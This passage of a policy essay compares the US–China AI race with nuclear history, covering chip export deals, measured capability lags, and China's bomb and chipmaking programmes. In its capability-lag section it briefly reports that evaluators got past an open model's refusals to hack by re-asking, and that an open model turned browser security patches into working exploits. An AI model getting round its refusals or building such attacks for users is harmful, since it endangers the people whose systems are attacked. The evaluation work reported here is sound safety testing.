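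The largest deals so far came from separate negotiations in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to align their security rules with America's to keep chips from reaching third parties. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

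These safeguards mostly concern who gets the chips, not whether they are used peacefully. They also protect an American lead. CNAS (2025) supported secure data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided that neither country overtook the United States in computing power. The chip rule of November 2026 added another check, because its limit on computing power for Chinese-headquartered companies also covers data centres in the Gulf.

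### A club of suppliers

Jacob Helberg, who had helped recommend a Manhattan Project for AGI, launched Pax Silica at the State Department in December 2025. Its members pledge to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, including Germany, India, Qatar and the European Union, according to Asianet Newsable's *US to launch AI supply chain credentialing pilot in Panama* (2026). A pilot in Panama would record where chips and other goods come from and speed vetted shipments through customs. The pilot is the part of Pax Silica most like nuclear accounting, but it tracks goods in transit, not after they are installed.

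On 15 November the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies was a shared task and promised five working groups, Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reported. Singapore was one of the nine, but membership evidently doesn't exempt a country from export controls. The next day, Commerce named Singapore among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of advanced chips leaking to other countries, and required licences for sales to all five, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Chips going to American-headquartered companies there can be exempt, The Vanguard USA reported.

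This makes Pax Silica a poor match for Atoms for Peace, which offered technology to countries that had none. It looks more like the groups in which nuclear suppliers coordinate their exports. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) claims that AI is achieving what decades of diplomacy could not, citing the fact that Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica within 48 hours of each other. But the two countries signed the same declaration about supply chains, which is a modest diplomatic step.

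The comparison with Eisenhower comes mainly from analysts such as O'Keefe. The call for proposals doesn't mention Eisenhower, and Helberg has preferred to compare computing power and minerals with the oil and steel of the last century. Officials who ask for an "IAEA for AI" draw on the agency Eisenhower proposed, but they usually mean its inspectors rather than the sharing of nuclear technology that made countries willing to admit them.

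### China's offer

China addresses poorer countries more directly. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. The same day, the government published an action plan for global AI governance that calls for helping the global South with computing infrastructure, training and access to AI, and encourages open-source development. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation again at the APEC summit that autumn.

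China's most useful offer to developing countries is free models, which they already have. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use, so a ministry in Kenya can download it without signing an agreement. China gets no pledge from the ministry, but it may gain influence and customers for Chinese hardware. Huawei has been expanding quickly in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

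Lawfare reported that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This suggests that customers who can switch easily will do so. But the figures are weak evidence of what governments in poorer countries choose, because OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who shop around, and the data excludes anyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

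### What a supplier can withhold

Canada couldn't take back a reactor, but fuel suppliers had more control. The United States had built two power reactors for India at Tarapur and supplied their enriched uranium. In 1978 Congress required countries like India to accept inspections of all their nuclear work before they could receive more fuel. India refused. France took over the fuel supply a few years later, so the American threat delayed and annoyed India but didn't deprive it of the reactors.

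A fuel cut-off can even backfire. The United States gave Iran a research reactor in 1967 and stopped fuelling it after the 1979 revolution. Argentina later supplied new fuel. When that ran low, Iran cited the reactor's needs as its reason for enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in 2010, which is most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

AI suppliers have more control if they sell access to a model on their own servers, since they can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A chip supplier can refuse repairs and replacements, but the buyer can run its existing chips for years, and nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they have been downloaded.

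The same control worries customers, because a country that runs its hospitals on an American service has to trust every future American president not to switch it off. India learned from Tarapur that Congress can change the terms of a deal, and Just Security reports that unpredictable export policy is causing India to hedge against heavy reliance on American technology. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* presents the difficulty of changing vendors as an advantage for the United States, because buyers adopt American standards along with the software, but a buyer could see that difficulty as a reason not to sign.

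### Peaceful use and rival suppliers

India and its suppliers disagreed about whether a nuclear explosion could be "peaceful." The word would be even harder to define for AI, so a pledge to avoid specific acts would be more workable. A recipient might agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to let anyone use its computers to design biological weapons. The first promise is easier to check because a cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses.

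A pledge also restrains a recipient less if it can get the technology elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries. Each knew that a buyer who disliked its terms could ask the other. India's test led the two governments to meet Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany in London in 1975 to agree common conditions for nuclear exports. The seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A similar arrangement for AI would need to include China, which Pax Silica leaves out, and it would not control models that people have already downloaded.

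Still, sharing nuclear technology has sometimes led countries to accept limits on its use. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium on its own soil. It has since built four power reactors, which it bought from South Korea but which needed American approval because the design contained American technology. The Emirates was probably not seeking a bomb, so it gave up little by agreeing. The United States has similar leverage today over countries that want tens of thousands of the best chips, including the Emirates, but much less over a country that is content with a free Chinese model.

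## Nuclear latency and how fast rivals catch up in AI

A country can turn down American terms for AI only if another supplier's models are nearly as good. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people in Washington came to believe that China's models were nearly as good as American ones.

### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full model in December, so on those tests DeepSeek was between six weeks and four months behind.

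A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

The reported cost of $6 million alarmed investors most. That figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it built R1. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 each, or $5.6 million. The claim is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its learned numbers for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

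6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's chips could train V3 in the time it reported, but the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and failed experiments, and it also had to own or rent the chips. People were therefore wrong to compare the figure with an American company's whole budget. Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost but not a shockingly low one.

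Andreessen's comparison to Sputnik was fair, though perhaps not for the reason he intended, because Americans overestimated the Soviet lead after Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957, on a rocket it had designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and Americans concluded that they had fallen behind. The United States launched its own satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months later. Politicians kept warning of a "missile gap" until 1961, when satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead.

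American officials drew different lessons from DeepSeek. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, took it as a reason both to compete harder and to negotiate. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a May 2025 talk to AI researchers, he claimed that China's breakthroughs had "erased our lead". He asked for tighter export controls but thought they might be too late and that the United States would probably need "a grand bargain with the Chinese". He said that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radioactive traces, whereas dozens of sites already have the computing power, electricity and expertise that AGI needs.

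Trump's AI Action Plan required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. But in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one comparison of front-end coding. Axios then published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), 14 months after Beall had declared that lead gone.

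### How Iran's breakout time went from months to a year

Nuclear planners have long worried about rivals who are close behind. A latent state is one that could build a bomb but hasn't. Planners judge such a state partly by its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and wanted to lengthen it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. That would give governments time to notice a rush to build a bomb and respond.

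A rough calculation shows how the limits did this. Engineers count the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from reactor fuel, because most of the work is already done. Before the deal Iran had several tonnes of uranium enriched to reactor level and about 10,000 centrifuges running, each of which did perhaps 0.9 units of work a year:

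1,500 ÷ (10,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17 years, or two months

The deal left Iran with 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. That much gas would supply only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium, which raises the total to about 4,400 units:

4,400 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years

Shrinking the stockpile did more than removing centrifuges. With 5,060 centrifuges and the old stockpile, Iran would still have needed only about four months.

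Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. By July 2024 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, thought breakout would take one or two weeks. Breakout would have given Iran only the material for a weapon. Building a working weapon could take months more, and fitting it to a missile could take even longer.

### Why a state might stop short

A latent state can gain influence without building a weapon. Japan has excellent engineers and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. So both China and the United States have to consider how Japan would react if it felt abandoned by the United States. Iran traded some of its latency for access to oil markets and its frozen money.

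In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that states bargaining over their nuclear latency have the most leverage when they have some capability but are not close to a bomb. A state with too little capability cannot make a believable threat to build one, and a state that is nearly there cannot make a believable promise to stop. Latency can also provoke an attack, as happened to Iran in June 2025.

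Stopping short of a nuclear weapon is easier because the threshold is clear. The amount of uranium a bomb needs is roughly known, inspectors can measure a country's stock, and a government can stop below that amount and show that it has stopped. States often take years to decide what to do, which gives allies time to offer protection and governments time to change their minds.

The states that did build a bomb were slow by the standards of AI. After the American test of 1945, the Soviet Union took four years to follow (1949), Britain seven (1952), France more than 14 (1960) and China more than 19 (1964). Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Only nine states have the bomb today.

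### Measuring a lag in AI

Researchers have to infer that an AI company has caught up from its scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, because no physical signal reveals it the way ground tremors can reveal a nuclear test. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

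For each day between 1 January and 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. This rule is generous because a model that is probably slightly worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

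Two other problems probably make the estimate too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of benchmark and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies with closed models also sometimes don't release their best models, so outsiders have no scores for them.

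AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on its simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

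AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it doesn't know how to break in. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do better with them.

CAISI (2026) gave a larger figure, judging in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which models answered which questions correctly. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given problem. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 12. On a problem that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent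 of the time.

The tests DeepSeek chose had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's results show how both estimates could be honest, since the lag depends heavily on which skills the tests cover. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 44 percent on a private test of converting software from one programming language to another, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. According to the newsletter Interconnects, both CAISI and Epoch AI also test coding with a simple setup and a fixed budget, rather than with the specialised tools that developers train their models to use.

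| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many skills | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many skills | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
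| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight and Chinese models overlap a lot, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American ones publish theirs.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a very different number, a gap of around 3 percent. A percentage of this sort can mislead by suggesting near parity. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) recounts that Stanford's AI Index reported a similar gap of 2.7 percent in March, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores means very little. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Arena voters also judge everyday answers, and few of them ask for a month of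 research.

In every estimate given in months, followers in AI catch up much faster than the Soviet Union did, even though the Soviets had spies at Los Alamos and built their first bomb as a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

### What would "AI latency" be?

Applying the idea of nuclear latency to AI requires specifying what a latent country has, and chips are the obvious candidate. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But computing power predicts the lag poorly. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in computing power at about 16 times, yet finds China only about six months behind. Epoch AI's data show that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with perhaps an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and released it less than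 six months later with nearly the same score. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

Talent helps explain this. Researchers in China publish a lot of original work, and the analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that copying did not fully explain their progress. But skilled people don't guarantee a frontier model. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, partly because Chinese companies have too few chips for them to test ideas.

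The ability to copy may matter as much as either. Heffernan summarises an Institute for Progress analysis, which estimated that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap by distilling American models. The estimate depends on how well computing power predicts a lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and China's embassy called such accusations unfounded.

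Stolen weights hardly fit the idea of latency, because a state that steals them has skipped the waiting period.

The most useful definition of AI latency is probably the time a developer would need to match today's best model, given its chips, its staff and what it can copy. The lags in the table are rough measures of that. But this definition leaves out restraint, which made nuclear latency politically interesting. Japan could build a bomb and has decided not to, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to take the lead and haven't managed to. A better match for Japan might be the United Arab Emirates, which is acquiring enormous data centres without a leading model of its own. But the Emirates could not easily bargain with a promise to stop short of AGI, since there is no agreed definition of AGI and inspectors cannot yet see what a data centre is training.

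### A follower's prize

China tested its first bomb in 1964, 19 years after the United States. By then the United States had tens of thousands of warheads, some of them hundreds of times more powerful than China's. Despite starting so late, China still gained most of what it wanted, because a rival now had to consider the loss of a city, and better American bombs did nothing to protect American cities from Chinese ones.

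How much a seven-month lag behind the best AI models matters depends on the task. An attacker targeting a hospital with outdated software needs only a model that is good enough, even if a better one exists. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases whose users had not yet received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports both this result and the finding that GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by six to seven months.

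A follower's old model is less useful for breaking into a network that a newer model defends, or for selling against a company with a newer model, and it may be worth very little in those contests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, and they think the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are good enough for many paid coding tasks.

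### Is it futile to hold on to a lead?

Some people conclude from the short lags that neither a monopoly on advanced AI nor non-proliferation is possible. The evidence for this is strong for models that already exist. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. AISI's testers got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals to hack by asking again, and estimated that a run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with that model. Trying to stop every buyer, as nuclear suppliers do, makes no sense for models that people can get without buying them.

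The US-China commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, warned in *Two Loops* (2026) that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the world's users to cheap Chinese models, and with those users the power to set technical standards.

But "futile" is too strong, because defenders can use even a few months, which AISI calls "preparation time". Delay was also most of what non-proliferation achieved in some countries. The lag may also grow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published soon after the model caused alarm in July, found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could widen to nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and American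 companies block distillation.

Others think a lead of even a few months could be decisive, because AI may speed up its own development. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 expects that if current trends hold for two or three more years, AI will do work that takes people months or years. The blogger concludes that the gap between US and Chinese models "changes who controls the future".

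Suppose two countries each advance one step a month in AI ability, and the follower is six months, or six steps, behind. Once AI reaches a certain level, it makes research three times faster. The leader reaches that level first and takes 18 steps over the next six months while the follower is still getting there. From then on both move at the faster pace, with the follower 18 steps behind. The lag is still six months, but the leader's advantage in ability has tripled. If research keeps accelerating as the models improve, the advantage keeps growing.

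So the leaders' advantage in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays steady, which makes the gap in ability the better measure to watch. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open-weight and closed models was about 7 points in an October 2025 analysis and 8 points in a May 2026 one, a difference within the margin of error. If AI research had begun to pull ahead of the followers, the change was not yet visible on the index, though it might not be if companies were keeping their best models private.

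*High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line and that an advantage in AI brings a proportionate advantage in growth and power. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the assumption that the contest will be decided within a couple of years, and notes that Amodei had made a version of the same argument in January 2025.

Nuclear history gives both sides something. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not get control of world affairs from it. The Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when they had no bomb, because they judged correctly that Truman would not use his over the city's supply routes. A lead is decisive only if its owner can and will do something with it before it runs out. AI might give its owner more to do than threaten mass killing, such as making scientific discoveries or breaking into a rival's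 computers, and a government might use those advantages more readily. (The rival might also try to sabotage the leader first.)

### How much of the lead can be spent

The length of the US lead in AI is now used in arguments about whether the country has time to be careful. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led, so he wanted the lead to be as large as possible.

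On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who held this view how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that many are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and that no measured lead will ever feel safe to them. She seems right about some officials. Eisenhower had secret spy-plane photographs suggesting that the missile gap was not real, but they did little to calm the public argument.

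The published lags measure how quickly Chinese companies follow American ones that are still advancing and whose models they can copy. If the Americans stopped, the Chinese would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, with fewer chips. The Soviets tested a copied bomb four years after the first American test, but took six more years to test a two-stage hydrogen bomb. A government therefore can't use the published lags to determine how long it could slow down before a rival with nobody to follow overtook it.

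## China's "two bombs, one satellite" and AI self-reliance

Chinese leaders have their own example of catching up after foreign help stopped. China's "two bombs, one satellite" programme gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite between 1955 and 1970. In 2023 a prominent Chinese scientist asked the government to treat AGI as a project of the same rank. In two major speeches on technology and AI, Xi Jinping called for the "new whole-nation system", which has its roots in the bomb programme, though he did not use the phrase "two bombs, one satellite" in either.

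### The programme behind the slogan

The word translated as "bomb", *dan*, is also part of the Chinese word for a guided missile. *China's 'Two Bombs and One Satellite' legacy fuels nuclear, space advancement* (Gao, 2024) counts the two "bombs" as the atomic bomb and the missile, while other accounts pair the atomic bomb with the hydrogen bomb. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, exploded a nuclear warhead carried by a missile in 1966, and tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The satellite, Dong Fang Hong I, went into orbit on 24 April 1970. China went from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while the United States took more than seven years.

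Mao Zedong decided to build the bomb in January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan in which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons against China. The country was poor and had little scientific industry, so only a few projects received substantial funding, according to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025). The Communist Party's top leaders ran these projects themselves. From 1962 they did so through a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, which could call on ministries and factories across the country.

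At first they also had Soviet help. In 1954 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to assist with peaceful nuclear work, including a research reactor, uranium prospecting and training. In 1957 he added help with enriching uranium, extracting plutonium and designing warheads and missiles, and promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Historians used to attribute this generosity to his belief in world revolution. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) drew on newly opened archives to argue that he mainly wanted Mao's support in power struggles at home.

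By 1959 Khrushchev was secure in power and no longer trusted Mao, who had shelled an island off Taiwan the previous summer without consulting him. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet Central Committee refused, in its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, to send the sample bomb or its technical data, citing arms talks in Geneva. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960. The Chinese called their own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

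Some work stopped because equipment had not arrived or designs were incomplete. Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China considerably, but came far too late to stop the programme and may have made Mao more determined. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* goes further, concluding that China did not depend on Soviet aid, since it was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after that aid ended.

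That timing shows that China could finish without the Soviets, but not that it could have started without them. The uranium in the first bomb came from a plant at Lanzhou that Soviet engineers had helped plan and equip. China also relied on what its scientists had learned elsewhere. Of the 23 people the government honoured for the programme in 1999, 19 had studied abroad, most in the United States or Britain.

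### What famine and purges cost

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced farmers into collectives and caused a famine that killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people. Work at the main weapons base slowed drastically, according to the Nuclear Museum, and an order to make the Soviet equipment "more Chinese" delayed it further. In 1961 and 1962 senior leaders argued over whether a starving country should keep paying for the bomb, and decided it should.

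The Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966, turned the state against its scientists. The foreign training that had made many of them useful now led to suspicions that they were spies. In 1968 a mob beat the missile-materials expert Yao Tongbin to death, and Zhao Jiuzhang, who had proposed the satellite, killed himself. By September 1971 the authorities had persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear centre in Qinghai. Over 40 of them killed themselves, and five were executed. Zhou protected some leading scientists by putting their names on a list that Mao approved.

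Gao describes the "spirit" of the programme as patriotism, dedication, hard work and scientific courage. The scientists had all of these, but anyone who cites the programme as proof of what a determined state can do should also consider how that state mistreated them. It's hard to say how much sooner China would have had its missiles and satellite if the state had left the scientists alone.

### What Xi says about AI

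The older "whole-nation system" concentrated the country's resources on one purpose, and the bomb was its model case. Party leaders adopted a "new" version in 2019 and defined it more fully in 2022. Cheung reports that Chinese analysts see two main changes. Under Mao, the state usually gave a project to a single research institute, whereas teams from many industries now compete for the work. The new system is also supposed to draw on private money and market demand.

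The state still firmly controls the most important projects. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. Cheung thinks this brings the leadership of Chinese science almost back to its Cold War form. About two dozen national consortia work in areas such as industrial software, machine tools, new materials and networks of computing power. State-owned companies lead them, with universities and private firms as members.

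English readers can miss references to the system because translators use different names for it. Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, put it first among five tasks for Chinese science, and the translation calls it "the new structure for leveraging national capabilities". He never used the slogan "two bombs, one satellite" in the speech. The closest he came was praising socialism's advantages in "concentrating resources to accomplish major projects". But he also gave the market a "decisive role" in allocating scientific resources, and he wanted companies, including private ones, to lead or join national projects. He mentioned AI alongside quantum technology and biotechnology, and set a 2035 deadline for making China a scientific power.

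On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session entirely on AI. The official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), again includes the whole-nation system (here "the new national system") but not the slogan. Xi told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, where he admitted China had weaknesses. He wanted companies to lead innovation, stressed practical applications, and called for a system of risk warnings and emergency response. He did not mention AGI on either occasion.

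### Zhu Songchun's proposal

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he proposed raising AGI to the level of "two bombs, one satellite". He said AGI's influence would be "equivalent to the 'atomic bomb' in the field of information technology", according to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*. He feared that America's lead would grow, and asked for nationally planned clusters of research, industry and investment funds under Chinese control.

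Zhu made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body with more than 2,000 members. Its members submit thousands of proposals a year, and the government doesn't have to adopt any of them. Zhu's own institute would presumably have benefited from his proposal.

Other delegates that month proposed approaches less like a weapons programme. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, suggested pairing big technology companies with research institutes, as Microsoft had paired with OpenAI, and backing national open-source projects. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software, asked for a public computing platform that start-ups could use. The academic Kou Gang wanted more truly commercial start-ups, because he thought the few institutions building large models were wasting effort by imitating each other. Private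 Chinese companies later succeeded with open-weight models, which looks closer to these suggestions than to Zhu's.

Zhu later described AGI in other terms. In March 2024 he called it a typical "new quality productive force", Xi's term for advanced industry (CGTN, 2024). But that month Global Times also quoted him calling general AI a "crucial technological race".

By January 2025 Zhu was warning China against competing with the United States on American terms. Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reports his complaint that Americans had persuaded the world that general AI simply meant more data, more computing power and larger models. He preferred systems that learn many tasks from little data. This view is a problem for his own comparison with the bomb, because three countries had shown that a bomb would work by the time China started its programme, whereas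 nobody has built AGI and Zhu thinks the leading companies may be on the wrong path.

### The secret machine in Shenzhen

The Chinese project that most resembles the bomb programme is an effort to build chipmaking machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. EUV machines print the finest circuits, and so far only ASML sells them.

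An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into a very hot plasma that gives off ultraviolet light, which mirrors focus onto a silicon wafer. The Chinese prototype, finished in early 2025, could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. Its optics were the main problem, because the team couldn't get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

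Anonymous sources told Reuters that the project was China's version of the Manhattan Project. The government runs it, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Former ASML engineers work there under false names, some recruited with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Huawei's semiconductor teams often sleep at work during the week and, like most teams under General Groves in the Manhattan Project, don't know what other teams are doing.

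Like the bomb programme, the project depends on foreign knowledge even though it aims to escape foreign control. The team has copied ASML's designs and salvaged parts from old machines, and people familiar with the work said this would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The team also has the advantage of knowing that the machine can work. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips, and a follower can skip some of ASML's mistakes.

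China has made more progress with older machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser circuits. Chipmakers can print finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and wastes more chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China makes about five of these machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

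### Chips are harder to finish than a bomb

The embargo is the strongest part of the analogy. The Soviets withdrew their help in 1959 and 1960, and Washington has restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China since 2022. Both decisions gave Chinese leaders a reason to build what they could no longer count on buying. But the present embargo is less complete. Chinese chipmakers still buy ASML's less advanced machines, and China accounted for about 16 percent of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, Potkin reports.

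A bomb programme has largely succeeded once its first device explodes, and Mao didn't need many bombs. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) attributes his small arsenal to a gap with the superpowers that looked impossible to close. It says he compared matching their arsenals to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". An AI industry, by contrast, has to keep replacing its chips in large numbers.

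A factory also has to make those chips reliably. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 manufacturing steps, and any mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the share of good chips is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, it is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent

An improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point at each step gives the second factory about two and a half times as many good chips from the same number of wafers. A state can order engineers to build one working machine, but gains like this usually come from years of production for demanding customers. Analysts at JPMorgan made a similar point about the Shanghai machines, which have not yet been shown to work reliably over thousands of wafers.

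Chip customers can also look abroad for a better product, a choice the Chinese army did not have with the bomb in 1964. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cites an estimate that the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Companies that can get better foreign chips will want them, which is why Beijing held up Nvidia's deliveries in 2026.

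The likeness is weakest for AI models. China's bombs came from state laboratories, but its best models have come from companies such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, a venture-backed start-up. These companies publish many of their models' weights, whereas Mao's weapons laboratories kept their designs secret. They are less independent of the state than American companies are, because the party can direct them if it chooses, but so far it has mostly let them compete.

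### A race to AGI, or a supply chain of its own?

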